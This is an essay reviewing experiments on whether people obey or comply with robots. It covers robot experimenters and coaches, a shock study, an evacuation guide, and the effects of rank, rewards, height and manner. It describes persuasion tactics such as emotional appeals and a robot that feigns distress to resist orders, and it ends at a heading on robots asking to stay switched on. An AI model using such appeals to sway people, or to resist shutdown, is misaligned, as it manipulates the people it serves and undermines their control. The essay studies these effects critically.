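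The researchers measured how long people kept practising between their first and fifth requests. The first study had 60 civilians and the second had 91 cadets from the US Air Force Academy. The coach was a human, a Nao, a modified Roomba (a disc-shaped cleaning robot) or, for the cadets only, a Baxter (a humanoid robot about six feet tall). These robots ran on their own, without a hidden operator.

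| Coach | Civilians: average extra practice | Cadets: average extra practice |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 21.5 minutes | 27.6 minutes |
| Nao | 9.6 minutes | 8.8 minutes |
| Modified Roomba | 9.8 minutes | 11.4 minutes |
| Baxter | Not included | 7.8 minutes |

In both studies, people practised longer for the human than for any of the robots (p < 0.001 for each comparison), and there were no significant differences between the robots. Neither the Baxter's size nor the cadets' training appeared to make people practise longer for a robot, although the researchers had expected that a bigger robot might seem more imposing and that cadets might be more compliant than civilians. Participants were about as accurate under a robot as under a human, so they weren't just clicking through the images.

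No group practised without a coach, so it is hard to say how much of the ten minutes or so was due to the robots, as the researchers acknowledge. The "Advance to Testing" button did nothing the first four times with every coach, and people might have worked through a few more images after each failed attempt even if the refusal had been a line of text on the screen.

The human coach may also have had advantages that the robots lacked. Only one person played the part in each study, so the results partly reflect how those two people came across. In the second study, she was a fourth-year cadet and most participants were in their first year. If they recognised her seniority, they were responding to her actual rank as well as to her being human.

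### Shocks on a robot's orders

Grzyb, Maj and Doliński (2023), in *Obedience to robot. Humanoid robot as an experimenter in Milgram paradigm*, used electric shocks, as Milgram had. At SWPS University in Poland, a professor ordered 20 people to shock someone in an adjacent room, and a robot ordered another 20 to do the same. The researchers screened out people who might know about Milgram's experiment.

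Reports of this study often say that 90 percent of participants followed every instruction, which is true of each group and of the two combined. Science in Poland reports that two of the 20 people in each group refused, leaving 18 who pressed all ten buttons. The two who refused the professor stopped at the seventh and ninth buttons, and the two who refused the robot both stopped at the eighth.

The Polish participants had ten levels to get through, while Milgram's had 30. In Milgram's 1963 experiment, 26 of 40 participants (65 percent) went to the end, but all 40 got past the tenth level. The Polish result is therefore not evidence that people have become more obedient since 1963.

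Grzyb and colleagues conclude that it made no difference to participants' reactions whether a professor or a robot gave the orders. The samples are too small to establish that. If 18 of 20 people obey, the true rate in the wider population could be a good deal higher or lower than 90 percent. One standard way to estimate the range is the Wilson interval:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

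Here p is the observed proportion, 0.9, n is the number of people, 20, and z is 1.96 for 95 percent confidence. The formula becomes (0.996 ± 0.163) ÷ 1.192, which gives a range of about 70 to 97 percent for both the professor and the robot. Combined, the two intervals are consistent with the professor being up to about 21 percentage points more or less effective than the robot. Showing that the two rates were within ten points of each other would take roughly 150 people in each group.

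The procedure also leaves little room for a difference between human and robot to appear. If nearly everyone presses ten buttons for the professor, a robot can't do much better, and it could do as well with considerably less authority. The Manitoba task separated the two better because a fair number of people quit. A version of the shock procedure that made refusal easier, perhaps by putting the learner in the same room, would be a harder test for the robot.

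Even so, 18 people pressed every button when a robot told them to. Maj told Science in Poland that, to the researchers' knowledge, this was the first study to show people willing to harm another person on a robot's orders. That conclusion holds regardless of the comparison with the professor, but only if participants believed the shocks were real. Some may have suspected that a university wouldn't let a robot hurt anybody.

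### Slower work under a robot

Two years later, most of the same researchers used the file-renaming task again. In *Comparing obedience and efficiency in tedious task performance*, Maj, Grzyb and colleagues (2025) found 63 percent obedience to a humanoid robot and 75 percent to a human. According to an announcement from SWPS University, the robot was a Pepper and the researchers randomly assigned participants to the two groups. The robot or the human encouraged participants who seemed reluctant to continue, for instance if they paused for more than ten seconds.

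The abstract calls the robot's rate "notably lower", but this is a description, not a test result. The university's announcement gives neither the number of participants nor any statistical tests, and a difference of 12 percentage points could easily arise by chance in a small study. If the true rates were 63 and 75 percent, researchers would need about 230 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent level. The percentages alone are therefore weak evidence that people obey a human more than a robot, although they point in the same direction as the Manitoba and coaching results.

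The larger difference was in how people worked. They took an average of 82 seconds per file under the robot and 23 seconds under the human, and they renamed an average of 224 files under the robot and 355 under the human. The time per file differed by a factor of 3.6, but the number of files differed by a factor of only 1.6. One possible explanation is that the researchers averaged each person's own time per file, so a few people who had nearly stopped working could have greatly raised the robot group's average. The number of files is probably a better measure of how much work got done, though it also depends on how long people stayed.

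If the difference is real, it matters to anyone who wants a robot to supervise staff, because a person who stays for the whole session but works slowly counts as obedient, yet the employer gets much less work. In the coaching experiments, however, people searched the images about as accurately for a robot as for a human. The radar task may have been more interesting, and participants expected to take a test on it, so they had their own reasons to do it well. Someone renaming files has no such reason to work hard once the supervisor seems easy to ignore.

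### Do participants obey the robot or the university?

A participant who obeys a robot in a laboratory may really be obeying the people who put it there. Chang, Rea and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Authoritative Presence in Social Robots*, make this objection to the Manitoba and coaching studies, among others. In each case, they argue, a researcher had to introduce the robot as an experimenter or coach, so its authority came from outside the robot. They also describe an android modelled on a famous professor. It persuaded participants to do questionable things, such as shredding documents, but only when the participants already knew of the professor's achievements.

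The experimenters largely agree that the authority may lie with a person rather than the robot. Cormier and colleagues raise the possibility of "a deflection of the authority role from the robot to a person". *Robot Authority in Human-Robot Teaming* calls the human experimenter the "true" authority and says the coaches' authority was delegated. It also suggests that participants may not have accepted that delegation, since several complained that the coaches' feedback didn't help them.

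The university's authority might explain why anyone in the Manitoba experiment obeyed at all, but it doesn't explain why 86 percent obeyed the actor and 46 percent obeyed the Nao, since the same university backed both. The researchers had also told participants that they could leave at any time, so in a sense the robot was contradicting the university. Participants may have thought it was passing on a change of plan.

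The SWPS shock experiment better fits the objection that people were obeying the university rather than the robot. If they were, it shouldn't matter much whether a professor or a robot passed on the orders, and the two groups did obey at the same rate. But each group had only 20 people, and nearly all of them obeyed, so the robot could still have had some authority of its own.

Geiskkovitch and colleagues compared an apparently autonomous robot with a remotely controlled one. If people are really obeying a human behind the robot, telling them that a human is controlling it should increase their obedience. The researchers found no such effect, although they could have missed one because their groups were small. Participants may also have thought the university was in charge in both conditions, in which case the comparison wouldn't test whether they were obeying a human rather than the robot.

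A better experiment would vary the robot and the institution separately. A robot and a human would each give the same orders, once at a university and once in a rented office on behalf of an unknown company. If obedience to the robot fell sharply in the office while obedience to the human did not, that would suggest the robot's authority came mostly from the university. Milgram tested the human half of this design when he moved his experiment from Yale to an office building in Bridgeport, Connecticut, where 19 of 40 participants continued to the highest shock. The university setting seemed to increase obedience, but many people obeyed without it.

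Researchers could also replace the robot with an on-screen notice that uses the same words. If people obeyed the notice just as often, there would be no reason to attribute their obedience to the robot. The Manitoba experiment with a computer server was close to this test, and 50 percent of participants obeyed the server, which suggests that a humanlike body adds little. *Robot Authority in Human-Robot Teaming* proposes testing a coach that is only a voice, and a condition with no coach.

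The most direct test of whether participants are obeying the robot or the university would be to have the robot contradict the experimenter. Halfway through the session, the experimenter would return, tell the participant she had done enough, and leave. The robot would then tell her to continue. A participant who had been obeying the university would go home. One who stayed might be obeying the robot or might just be curious about what it would do next, so the researchers would have to ask her why she stayed.

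Chang and colleagues tried to give a robot authority through its behaviour alone. They interviewed 11 HRI researchers about how they keep participants from noticing a hidden operator, then had a Pepper robot do the opposite by chatting freely, replying after irregular delays, moving unevenly and commenting on things it wasn't looking at. This behaviour was meant to make people sense an unusually capable machine, or perhaps a human behind it, without connecting it to any particular institution. The researchers showed people in Taiwan videos of the robot as a guide in a history museum, and kept 942 responses for analysis. Each participant imagined receiving four requests, such as walking the robot to its charger or donating 1,000 yen to robot research.

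Participants agreed to an average of 3.53 requests from this unusual robot and 3.42 from a more conventional one (p = 0.047). The counts for the individual requests imply slightly higher averages, 3.66 and 3.54, but about the same difference. That difference is very small, and agreeing required almost nothing of participants. In the unusual robot's group, 464 of 470 people agreed to the donation, but the money was imaginary. Participants also reported feeling less authority in the room with the unusual robot, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted.

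The experiment didn't remove the institution's influence either. Some participants said the robot had authority because it represented the museum. One said that being in a museum meant having to follow the guide's requests. Chang and colleagues suspect the question about "an authority in the room" made people think of the museum or the researchers. They also concede that the robot's livelier conversation may simply have made people like it more.

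In studies outside the laboratory, no experimenter introduces the robot. *Would You Obey an Aggressive Robot* reports a field study by Agrawal and Williams in which a robot told people what to do. Even there, the building's owner had presumably allowed the robot inside, and a passer-by could reasonably treat its instructions as the owner's.

For many practical purposes, it may not matter that a robot's authority comes from the institution using it. A hospital that has a robot tell visitors to leave a ward wants them to obey the hospital, and the experiments suggest that a robot can convey some of the hospital's authority, though usually less than a person can. The experiments give much less reason to think that people would obey a robot that wasn't acting for an institution.

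### Following a robot out of a building

People may also follow a robot because they think it knows something they don't. For *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*, Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016) staged a fire to see whether people would trust a robot guide. According to an account reproduced in Schneier's *People Trust Robots, Even When They Don't Inspire Trust*, a robot led each participant to a conference room to fill in a survey and read a magazine article. In some cases, it first went into the wrong room and drove around in a circle twice. In others, it stopped on the way and an experimenter said that it had broken down. A hidden researcher controlled the robot throughout.

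While the participant was reading with the door closed, the researchers filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. The participant opened the door and saw the smoke and the robot, which was now brightly lit and directing people to a different exit from the one they had come in by. All 26 participants in the main experiment followed it, including the half who had just watched it lose its way. In a smaller follow-up, the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible exit, and most people still didn't leave the way they had come in.

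This was compliance rather than obedience in Milgram's sense. Participants wanted to leave the building and the robot offered them a way out, so it had no reluctance to overcome, and it used no prods. In French and Raven's terms, it had expert power, whereas the Nao in Manitoba relied mainly on legitimate power. People who renamed files for a Nao they thought was broken didn't need to believe it was right, only that they should do what it said.

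The distinction affects what designers should do. If people follow a guide robot because they think it is competent, seeing it make mistakes should put them off, and the robot could warn them that it might be wrong, as Maj recommends. Robinette and colleagues' results are discouraging, though, because people followed the robot even after seeing it go wrong a few minutes earlier. They may have thought that a robot that couldn't find a conference room could still have been programmed with the fire exits. They also had little time to think, with an alarm going off and smoke in the hallway.

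The university may have influenced these participants as well. People in a campus building could assume that whoever was responsible for fire safety had approved the robot. That belief would make its directions seem more reliable without implying that it had a right to give orders. Researchers could test this by telling some participants that the robot was part of the building's safety system and others that a student had left it there.

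A robot guide can also give reasons for its directions. In *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation*, Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues (2020) simulated an emergency in which a crowd of animated people headed one way and the robot pointed another. Participants were more likely to follow the robot when it explained itself. An explanation can help people judge whether the robot is right, but a mistaken robot that explains itself confidently could lead them further into the building.

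## Experiments that change a robot's rank, incentives or appearance

Comparing a robot with a human experimenter can show how much less authority the robot has. Designers can't make a robot human, but they can choose its role, what it offers or threatens, its height and how it speaks. Researchers study these choices by comparing versions of the same robot, usually in situations where participants can refuse with few consequences. The results therefore concern compliance and persuasion more than obedience in Milgram's sense.

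### Changing the robot's rank

*Persuasive robots should avoid authority* (Saunderson and Nejat, 2021) gave a Pepper robot either a senior role, as an authority, or a junior one, as a peer. According to Popular Science's *Do we trust robots enough to put them in charge?*, 32 people aged 18 to 41 were randomly assigned to meet the robot in one role or the other. In the authority role, Pepper was the experimenter. It called participants in when they knocked and told them to have a seat, with no other person in the room. Saunderson, watching through a camera, said that most people were visibly uncomfortable for the first 30 seconds to two minutes. In the peer role, Saunderson was the experimenter and told participants that Pepper was just there to help.

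Participants then did attention and memory tasks that were hard enough to make a second opinion welcome. They gave an answer, heard the robot's suggestion and gave a final answer, and the researchers measured how much the suggestion had changed their answer. The robot was more persuasive as a peer than as an authority. The researchers had expected the opposite, because authorities are usually more persuasive among people. Saunderson told Popular Science that the peer was about 60 percent persuasive with both men and women, while the authority was about 45 percent persuasive with women and about 25 percent with men.

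The difference between men and women is based on a small sample. Each role had 16 participants, so if half were men, the 25 percent figure came from about eight people. Saunderson suggests that the men may have felt threatened by a robot in charge, but admits that this is speculative. He also offered an explanation that applies to everyone, telling U of T Engineering News, the University of Toronto's engineering news site, that people have no relationship or sense of shared identity with robots and may find it hard to see one as a legitimate authority.

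The two roles also differed because a human researcher vouched for the peer robot and nobody vouched for the authority robot. Participants might reasonably be more willing to take advice from a robot that a researcher had introduced than from one they found alone in a room. The researchers could have separated the effect of the role from the effect of the introduction by having Saunderson introduce the robot in both conditions and say in only one of them that it would run the session.

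Other experiments linked a robot's authority to its influence. Sembroski and colleagues (2017) studied a human's authority and whether the robot belonged to the participant's group. According to the summary of their study in *Studying the Effects of Robot Intervention on School Shooters in Virtual Reality* (McClurg, 2025), people were more likely to comply with a robot they thought had more authority than the experimenter. As in the Manitoba experiments, though, people may have seen the robot as having authority because they complied with it, rather than the reverse.

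In *Should I Follow the Human, or Follow the Robot?*, Hou, Lee and Jung (2023) put each participant in a team with one human and one robot. According to McClurg's summary, participants were significantly more influenced by whichever of the two had authority. The subtitle's claim that robots in power "can have more influence than humans" applies when a robot leader is compared with a human teammate who has no authority. It doesn't follow that a robot leader would have more influence than a human leader.

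In *Why Don't People Follow Robot Leaders?*, Cao, Chen and colleagues (2026) try to explain why these findings disagree. They argue that people comply with power when they accept it as legitimate, and they tested this in three preregistered experiments with 431 participants in total. In the first two, either a robot or a human had power over the other members of a small team. Participants received reasons to see that power as legitimate, reasons to see it as illegitimate, or no explanation. The reasons concerned competence and the fairness of the procedure for assigning power. Participants complied more with a robot whose power seemed legitimate than with one whose power did not.

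In the third experiment, Cao and colleagues let participants form their own view of the leader's legitimacy. Participants saw a robot leader as less legitimate than a human leader, and this difference statistically accounted for their lower compliance with the robot. The result fits the theory, but it's weaker evidence than the first two experiments because the researchers didn't manipulate legitimacy. Participants who had already decided to ignore the robot might have called it illegitimate to justify their decision. All three experiments were also controlled online studies in which people made allocation decisions under uncertainty, mostly with a virtual robot. People who accept an on-screen robot as team leader may respond differently to a physical robot that accompanies them at work, such as on a hospital ward.

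### A supervisor that hands over the wrong ingredient

Rank matters most when the party in charge is wrong. *What If It Is Wrong* (Karli, Cao and Huang, 2023) tested this with a pretend cooking task at Johns Hopkins University. A robot arm stood across a table from the participant, who could see the recipe on a monitor but couldn't reach the ingredients. As a supervisor, the robot gave spoken step-by-step instructions and passed each ingredient when it was needed. As a subordinate, it said it was still learning and waited for the participant to ask for each ingredient by saying "Please give me a" and the ingredient's name.

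The researchers programmed the robot to hand over one wrong ingredient in each of two recipes, a mushroom instead of sausage in one and zucchini instead of spinach in the other. Participants cooked with the wrong ingredient in 9 of 30 trials with the supervisor robot and in none of 35 trials with the subordinate robot. In four of those nine trials, the participant hadn't noticed the mistake. In the other five, the participant pointed it out aloud and then used the ingredient anyway.

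The contrast is sharper in the first recipe, where eight of the nine cases occurred. After exclusions, 8 of the 15 people who worked with the supervisor robot used its wrong ingredient, compared with none of the 17 recorded with the subordinate robot. The researchers lost the recording of an 18th person's first recipe with the subordinate. If the robot's role had made no difference, the chance that all eight would be in the supervisor's group would be C(15,8) ÷ C(32,8), or about 1 in 1,600, where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k people from n.

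Karli and colleagues dropped five people who didn't perceive the supervisor as having authority. This is questionable because it leaves in the group those most receptive to the robot. But the exclusions don't explain the result. Even if all five had refused the wrong ingredient, the comparison would be 8 of 20 with 0 of 17, a difference that would happen by chance only about once in 300 times.

The result is harder to attribute to rank. A participant who has just asked the robot for sausage will notice a mushroom, whereas someone following instructions can stop paying attention. The supervisor robot also sounded like an expert, while the subordinate described itself as a learner, and Karli and colleagues acknowledge that people may have assumed the apparent expert was always right. The supervisor also told people to chop the sausage and add it to the pot while handing them a mushroom. Anyone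 who cooked the mushroom was disobeying the robot's instruction but going along with its action, perhaps assuming it had a reason.

A cleaner experiment would change only the robots' titles and have both robots give the same instructions and hand over the same wrong ingredient. The effect might well be smaller. For a designer, though, the combination of title and behavior may be the relevant thing to test, because a real supervising robot would probably also give instructions and sound confident.

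Karli and colleagues also tested how a robot can regain trust. In the first recipe, the robot silently replaced the wrong ingredient with the right one. In the second, it said "Oops. I think I made a mistake" three seconds after the error. It then either promised to do better next time or explained that its vision system sometimes confused food of the same colour. From the first recipe to the second, trust rose by an average of 9.2 points on a 100-point scale among people who heard the promise, and by 4.5 points among those who heard the explanation (p = 0.020). The explanation may have raised trust less because it gave people a reason to expect the same mistake again.

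The supervisor gained more trust from the second recipe than the subordinate did, 9.9 points against 3.8. After the first recipe, when the robot had said nothing about its mistake, the two had not differed significantly. The researchers conclude that talking about an error restores trust, but everyone worked with the silent robot first, so people may simply have grown more comfortable with the arm. That objection doesn't affect the comparison between promise and explanation, because both groups went through the recipes in the same order.

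When the robot admitted its mistake promptly, only one person used the wrong ingredient, and Karli and colleagues recommend prompt admission as a safeguard. This is the most useful practical finding, but the fixed order also makes it harder to interpret, because participants had already seen the robot make a mistake by then. A robot can also admit only the errors it detects, which was not a problem in this experiment because the researchers had planned the mistakes.

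### Changing what the robot can give or take away

Saunderson and Nejat also gave Pepper control over money, which they call "real authority", as opposed to the "formal authority" that comes with a role. Real authority is closer to what French and Raven called reward and coercive power, since a fine works whether or not people accept the robot's right to impose it. Each participant did a set of three tasks twice, once with payments for correct answers and once with penalties for wrong ones. The robot was more persuasive when it offered rewards.

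The researchers explain this with prospect theory, which holds that people tend to avoid risks when they stand to gain and take them when they stand to lose. Suppose a participant half remembers a sequence and the robot suggests a different one. If she thinks the robot's answer is the safer bet, she'll take it when she could win a payment. If she faces a fine instead, she'll be more willing to gamble on her own memory. The explanation works only if participants thought the robot's answers were safer than their own, which was presumably more common when the tasks were hard.

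There are more ordinary explanations. People may have been annoyed at the prospect of a machine fining them. The university's account also says the rewards came first and the penalties second. If every participant had them in that order, people might have become better at the tasks by the second round and needed the robot's help less.

Pepper paid people for being right, not for agreeing with it, so a participant who was sure the robot had made a mistake had a financial reason to ignore it. The experiment therefore can't show how well a robot could get people to comply by paying them to do so, as with a bribe or a manager's bonus for staff who follow the plan.

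Other studies make coercion look more effective. McClurg cites research in which people complied more with a robot that used coercive language than with one that offered a reward, and more with negative language than with positive. These findings don't directly contradict the earlier ones, because a person can comply just to make the threats stop, without believing anything the robot says. Threatening her with a fine for a wrong answer doesn't help her work out which answer is right.

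A fair test of rewards against penalties would keep the amounts equal. In a ten-question task, one group could start with nothing and earn a dollar for each correct answer, while another started with ten dollars and lost one for each wrong answer. Participants with the same score would end up with the same money. A third group with no money at stake would show whether rewards increased the robot's influence, penalties reduced it, or both.

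Robots have more trouble when a punishment needs the offender's cooperation. According to McClurg's summary, Jois and Wagner (2021) found that people were less likely to comply with punishments when a robot administered them, and might not accept that a robot had the authority to punish. A computer can deduct a dollar from someone's payment without their cooperation, but a robot that tells someone to stay behind and do an extra task relies on that person to comply, so it needs legitimacy as well as control over the outcome.

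Rea and colleagues tested a less polite exercise coach, which Hou and colleagues cite in their review as an example of coercive power. It is a milder case, since the robot could do little to people except talk to them. They exercised harder for it, but they had already agreed to exercise, so they had less reason to resist than someone told to give up an answer. A clinic would also need to know whether patients came back the following week, since one hard session doesn't help a patient much if an unpleasant coach puts him off returning.

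### Changing the robot's height

Taller people tend to seem more competent and persuasive, and others are more likely to comply with their requests. In *A Matter of Height*, Faber, Grishko and colleagues (2025) looked for the same effect in a robot that barely resembled a human, a service table on wheels. The robot was made of stackable modules, so the researchers could make it 95 cm or 132 cm tall without changing the rest of its design.

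Forty-four students at Reichman University in Israel each did a ten-minute computer task, after which a researcher told them the experiment was over. While the researcher was away getting confirmation of their course credit, a hidden operator used a games controller to drive in the robotic table. It carried a tablet displaying an invitation to volunteer for a 300-question personality questionnaire, with a chance to stop after every 25 questions. Participants stayed seated in an armchair to reduce the effect of differences in their height.

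In the short robot's group, 17 of 22 people picked up the tablet, compared with 15 of 22 in the tall robot's group (p = 0.5). But people kept going longer for the short robot, answering an average of 132.9 questions, compared with 80.6 for the tall one. They also reported less discomfort with the short robot (1.87 against 2.74 on a nine-point scale) but rated the two about equally warm and competent.

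The statistical evidence is thin. Faber and colleagues report p = 0.05 for the difference in the number of questions, but their test statistic (F = 4.00, with 1 and 40 degrees of freedom) corresponds to p = 0.052. The p-value for discomfort is about 0.055. Both are just above the usual threshold of 0.05, though that threshold is arbitrary. The figures for questions also imply a 95 percent confidence interval from about zero to about 105 questions, so the true effect of the extra module could be negligible or very large.

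Participants never mentioned height as a reason. They said they had wanted to help or were curious, and those who stopped early had an exam to study for or had got bored. Height may still have influenced them, since people often don't know what has influenced them. Participants described the short robot more positively, and Faber and colleagues suspect that people comply with a robotic object because it seems cute, but with a tall person because of that person's power. They also considered whether a small robot seems vulnerable or childlike, but found no sign of this.

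A robot's height relative to a person's eye level may matter more than its height alone. The eyes of someone sitting in an armchair are usually 95 to 132 cm from the floor, so the tall table was probably slightly above participants' eye level and the short one below it. Faber and colleagues mention an earlier study in which people preferred talking to a robot below their eye level. A standing nurse would look down at either table, so the difference in height might not affect her response.

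A robot's height seems to have a different effect when its screen shows a person. In a 2013 experiment with telepresence robots, which carry a live video of a remote operator, Rae and colleagues found that when the robot was shorter than the participant, the operator had less authority and the participant felt more dominant in the conversation. Perhaps people apply the human rule about height only when they can see a person on the robot. A hospital might need robots of different heights if it wanted a remote physician to sound authoritative and a delivery robot to seem harmless.

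### Changing the robot's manner

A robot's voice and behaviour can suggest rank without anyone assigning it a role, but the effect depends a good deal on what people expect. In an experiment on lift use, Babel (2024) led participants to expect a humanoid delivery robot to be either submissive or assertive. The robot then commanded or appealed to people to give it priority, and either went in first or waited for the next ride. People accepted it less when it violated their expectations by giving a command or entering first. The robot was most effective when people expected it to be assertive and it then asked politely and went in first.

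That robot got its way while being polite, which suggests that designers can separate a robot's manner from its priority. A delivery robot carrying something urgent may need to take the lift, but it doesn't need to order people to let it. As with the dominant-looking four-legged robot in the walkway, a commanding manner can have drawbacks and no benefit.

People may also respond to whoever the robot is acting for. Babel, Hock and colleagues (2024), in *The Human Behind the Robot*, found that participants gave a robot more priority when they could see a representation of the human behind it. The researchers worry that someone who pushes past a robot may unknowingly be pushing past the person it represents. If a picture of a person changes how people treat a robot, then part of what looks like the robot's status in studies of rank may be that person's.

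A robot's tone and wording also affect whether people comply. Goetz and colleagues found that people complied more when a robot's tone matched the seriousness of the task, according to McClurg. Chang and colleagues cite an experiment in which people were more likely to follow a robot's suggestions when it used the language of an expert than when it only listed facts. A robot can therefore sound more expert without knowing more. In an earlier study by Saunderson, though, emotional appeals were the most effective strategy. A robot that said it would be happy if people took its advice did better than one that said it could count perfectly. People were more likely to help the robot even though they knew it had no such feelings.

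This finding fits the worry that an appealing robot could manipulate people who would have resisted a bossy one. In *Danger! This robot may be trying to manipulate you*, Young (2021) warns that the humanlike qualities that help a robot communicate can also make it dangerously persuasive. Making a robot less authoritative therefore does not reliably protect people from its influence.

Making a robot look more human doesn't consistently increase compliance. McClurg cites several experiments that varied how humanlike a robot was and found no significant effect, which agrees with the Manitoba and coaching results. In Agrawal and Williams's study of a robot security guard, people who perceived it as more humanlike complied more often. But the study measured perceptions, and people may see a robot as more humanlike because they have just complied with it. Siegel and colleagues found that a robot's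 voice affected compliance only among men, who complied more often when it sounded female.

### Does authority make a robot more persuasive?

In the title of their paper, Saunderson and Nejat advise designers of persuasive robots to avoid authority. But Hou, Lee and Jung found that authority gave a robot more influence over a team. Both groups could be right, because their robots had different jobs.

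Some of the disagreement comes from treating persuasion and compliance as the same outcome. Pepper's task was to change what people believed about a sequence they had just seen. The cooking robot directed people's actions, and five of them said aloud that it was wrong and then used what it gave them anyway, so they complied without being persuaded. When Pepper was in the authority role, people came in, sat down and worked through the tasks on its instructions, and every participant finished the study, but they gave less weight to its answers. A robot's rank could therefore increase a person's compliance and reduce their trust in its advice within the same half hour.

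This can't be the whole explanation, because Hou, Lee and Jung also studied influence on decisions. The kind of decision may matter. A memory question has a correct answer, and the robot's rank is no evidence that it knows the answer. When a team divides up resources, there may be no correct answer, and going along with the leader can be a sensible way to settle the matter. In Cao and colleagues' experiments, power also included control over the final decision and over bonuses, so a participant had practical reasons to agree with the leader even if unpersuaded.

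The robots also acquired their roles differently. Pepper was simply in charge when participants opened the door. In the team experiments, the set-up gave authority to either the robot or a human working alongside it. Cao and colleagues' first two experiments provide the best evidence that this difference matters, because they directly varied the justification for a robot's power. Their account would also explain why Pepper did better as a helper, since a human in charge had given it a job that made sense.

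Reactance is another possible explanation. Saunderson and Nejat suggest that people may have doubted the robot's legitimacy, seen its behaviour as dominant or felt that it threatened their autonomy. Each of these possibilities leads to a different prediction. If legitimacy was the problem, telling participants why Pepper was running the session should make it more persuasive. If its manner was the problem, a gentler script should help even without that explanation. If people were defending their autonomy, letting them choose whether to hear a suggestion should help.

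Reactance should also show in participants' answers. A participant who merely distrusts the robot will stick to her first answer, while one who resents it may move further from its suggestion, even to her own disadvantage. The researchers would need to report how many people moved in each direction, because an average can hide a few who deliberately did the opposite.

Saunderson and Nejat's experiment had 32 participants, so chance may also have exaggerated the difference between the roles. In the much larger video experiment by Chang and colleagues, compliance rose slightly while perceived authority fell, but this is limited evidence because the requests were imaginary.

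On balance, the evidence favours giving a robot rank when it has to coordinate people, and explaining to them how it got that rank. There is much less reason to give it rank to make people believe it. A robot telling visitors that visiting hours are over might do well to say that the ward sister sent it. If the same robot is trying to convince a patient that he has misremembered his dose, it would probably do better to act as an assistant and show him the prescription.

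An experiment could test this by having the same person introduce the same robot to every participant, as the leader to half of them and as a helper to the rest. The robot would tell everyone to do an extra set of tasks and would also suggest different answers to questions they had already answered. If the account here is right, the leader would get more people to do the extra tasks but would change fewer of their answers. If the leader did better at both, Saunderson and Nejat's advice would probably apply only to robots that nobody has introduced.

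### Design choices and their effects

The grades below show how strong the evidence is that each design choice, as the researchers tested it, had an effect. "Moderate" means repeated experiments with several hundred people in total, "limited" means a single study or a narrow comparison, and "weak" means chance or the order of events could easily explain the result.

| Design choice | Observed effect | Strength of evidence |
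|---|---|---|
| Put the robot in charge of a session instead of introducing it as a helper | People changed their answers less in response to its suggestions | Limited: Saunderson and Nejat tested 32 people, and a human introduced only the helper |
| Give the robot authority in a team that includes another human | It had more influence than the human without authority | Limited: Hou, Lee and Jung do not thereby show that a robot leader outweighs a human leader |
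| Give people reasons to see the robot's power as legitimate | More compliance than when its power seemed illegitimate | Moderate: Cao and colleagues ran preregistered experiments, but online |
| Have the robot give instructions and sound expert, instead of taking requests | In the first recipe, 8 of 15 people used a wrong ingredient, against 0 of 17 | Limited: Karli and colleagues found a clear difference, but rank may not be the cause |
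| Have the robot admit a mistake within seconds | Only one person then used the wrong ingredient | Weak: everyone had already seen the robot make a mistake |
| Have the robot promise to do better instead of explaining its mistake | Trust rose by 9.2 points instead of 4.5 | Limited: 33 people, one short session |
| Offer payments for right answers instead of fines for wrong ones | The robot's suggestions were more persuasive | Limited: 32 people, and the order of the rounds may have mattered |
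| Use coercive language instead of offering a reward | More compliance | Limited: McClurg cites one study, and fines had a different effect on persuasion |
| Let the robot administer punishments | People were less likely to comply | Limited: one study, by Jois and Wagner |
| Make an exercise coach less polite | People exercised harder but found it less friendly | Limited: one study, by Rea and colleagues |
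| Make a robotic table 95 cm tall instead of 132 cm | People answered 132.9 voluntary questions instead of 80.6 | Weak: Faber and colleagues tested 44 seated students, and the result is borderline |
| Lead people to expect an assertive robot, then have it ask politely and go first | More effective interactions at a lift | Limited: one study, by Babel |
| Show people the human whom the robot represents | They gave the robot more priority | Limited: one study, by Babel and colleagues |

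## Experiments in which a robot objects or refuses

Some researchers have built robots that resist people's orders. In most experiments with these robots, the robot protests, meaning it objects but leaves the person free to insist. Outright refusal is harder to study in person because the exchange may end there, so researchers have mostly tested it by showing people videos or written scenes.

### A robot that defends its tower

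Briggs and Scheutz (2014), in *How Robots Can Affect Human Behavior*, had students at Tufts University tell a Nao robot to knock down three towers of coloured cans. Before the task, while the experimenter was out of the room, the robot placed the last can on the red tower, raised its arms and told the participant it was very proud of its work. Participants' written instructions were to topple at least one tower, and the more cans they knocked over the better. The experimenter controlled the robot from outside the room.

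The robot obeyed every order from some participants, but objected when the others told it to knock down the red tower. After the first order, it pointed out that it had just built the tower, and after the second, that it had worked really hard on it. After the third, it said "Please, no!", knelt and made sobbing noises with its head in its hand. If the participant gave the order a fourth time, the robot walked slowly to the tower with its head down and knocked it over.

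In the first experiment, all 10 participants whose robot obeyed toppled the red tower, compared with 6 of the 10 whose robot protested. The reported p-value of 0.043 comes from a one-sided test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction. A two-sided test gives 0.087, so this result is weak by itself. In two more experiments, both with a protesting robot, 8 of 13 and 7 of 14 participants left the tower standing. (The paper's discussion implies 7 of 13, not 8.)

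Altogether, 19 of the 37 people who heard the protest spared the tower, while all 10 who heard no protest toppled it. If the protest made no difference, the chance that those 10 would all be among the 28 who toppled the tower is C(28,10) ÷ C(47,10), or about 1 in 400. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, though this figure is only a rough guide because the researchers didn't randomly assign the later participants to hear a protest or not.

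Even people who eventually had the robot topple the red tower often hesitated. In the first protest group, eight of the ten sent the robot to another tower after it objected, and the other two had already left the red one until last. Some tried to bargain, such as by offering to help rebuild the tower, although the robot supposedly understood only four commands. One participant rebuilt the yellow tower in front of the red one to trick the robot into knocking down both.

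In the third experiment, a second Nao watched the first one build the tower. The builder then left the room, and the second robot took the orders and protested on the builder's behalf. People spared the tower about as often as when the builder itself protested. Briggs and Scheutz conclude that the display of distress mattered more than which robot had been wronged. However, the two groups, of 13 and 14 people, were too small to rule out a large difference.

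*Why and How Robots Should Say 'No'* (Briggs, Williams and colleagues, 2021) reviews this research and reports that roughly a third to a half of participants stopped before the robot ran out of refusals. This held for humanoid and non-humanoid robots, and for spoken and written protests. But the stakes were always low, and Briggs and Scheutz doubt that many people would have spared the tower if offered a lot of money to knock it down.

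### Requests to stay switched on

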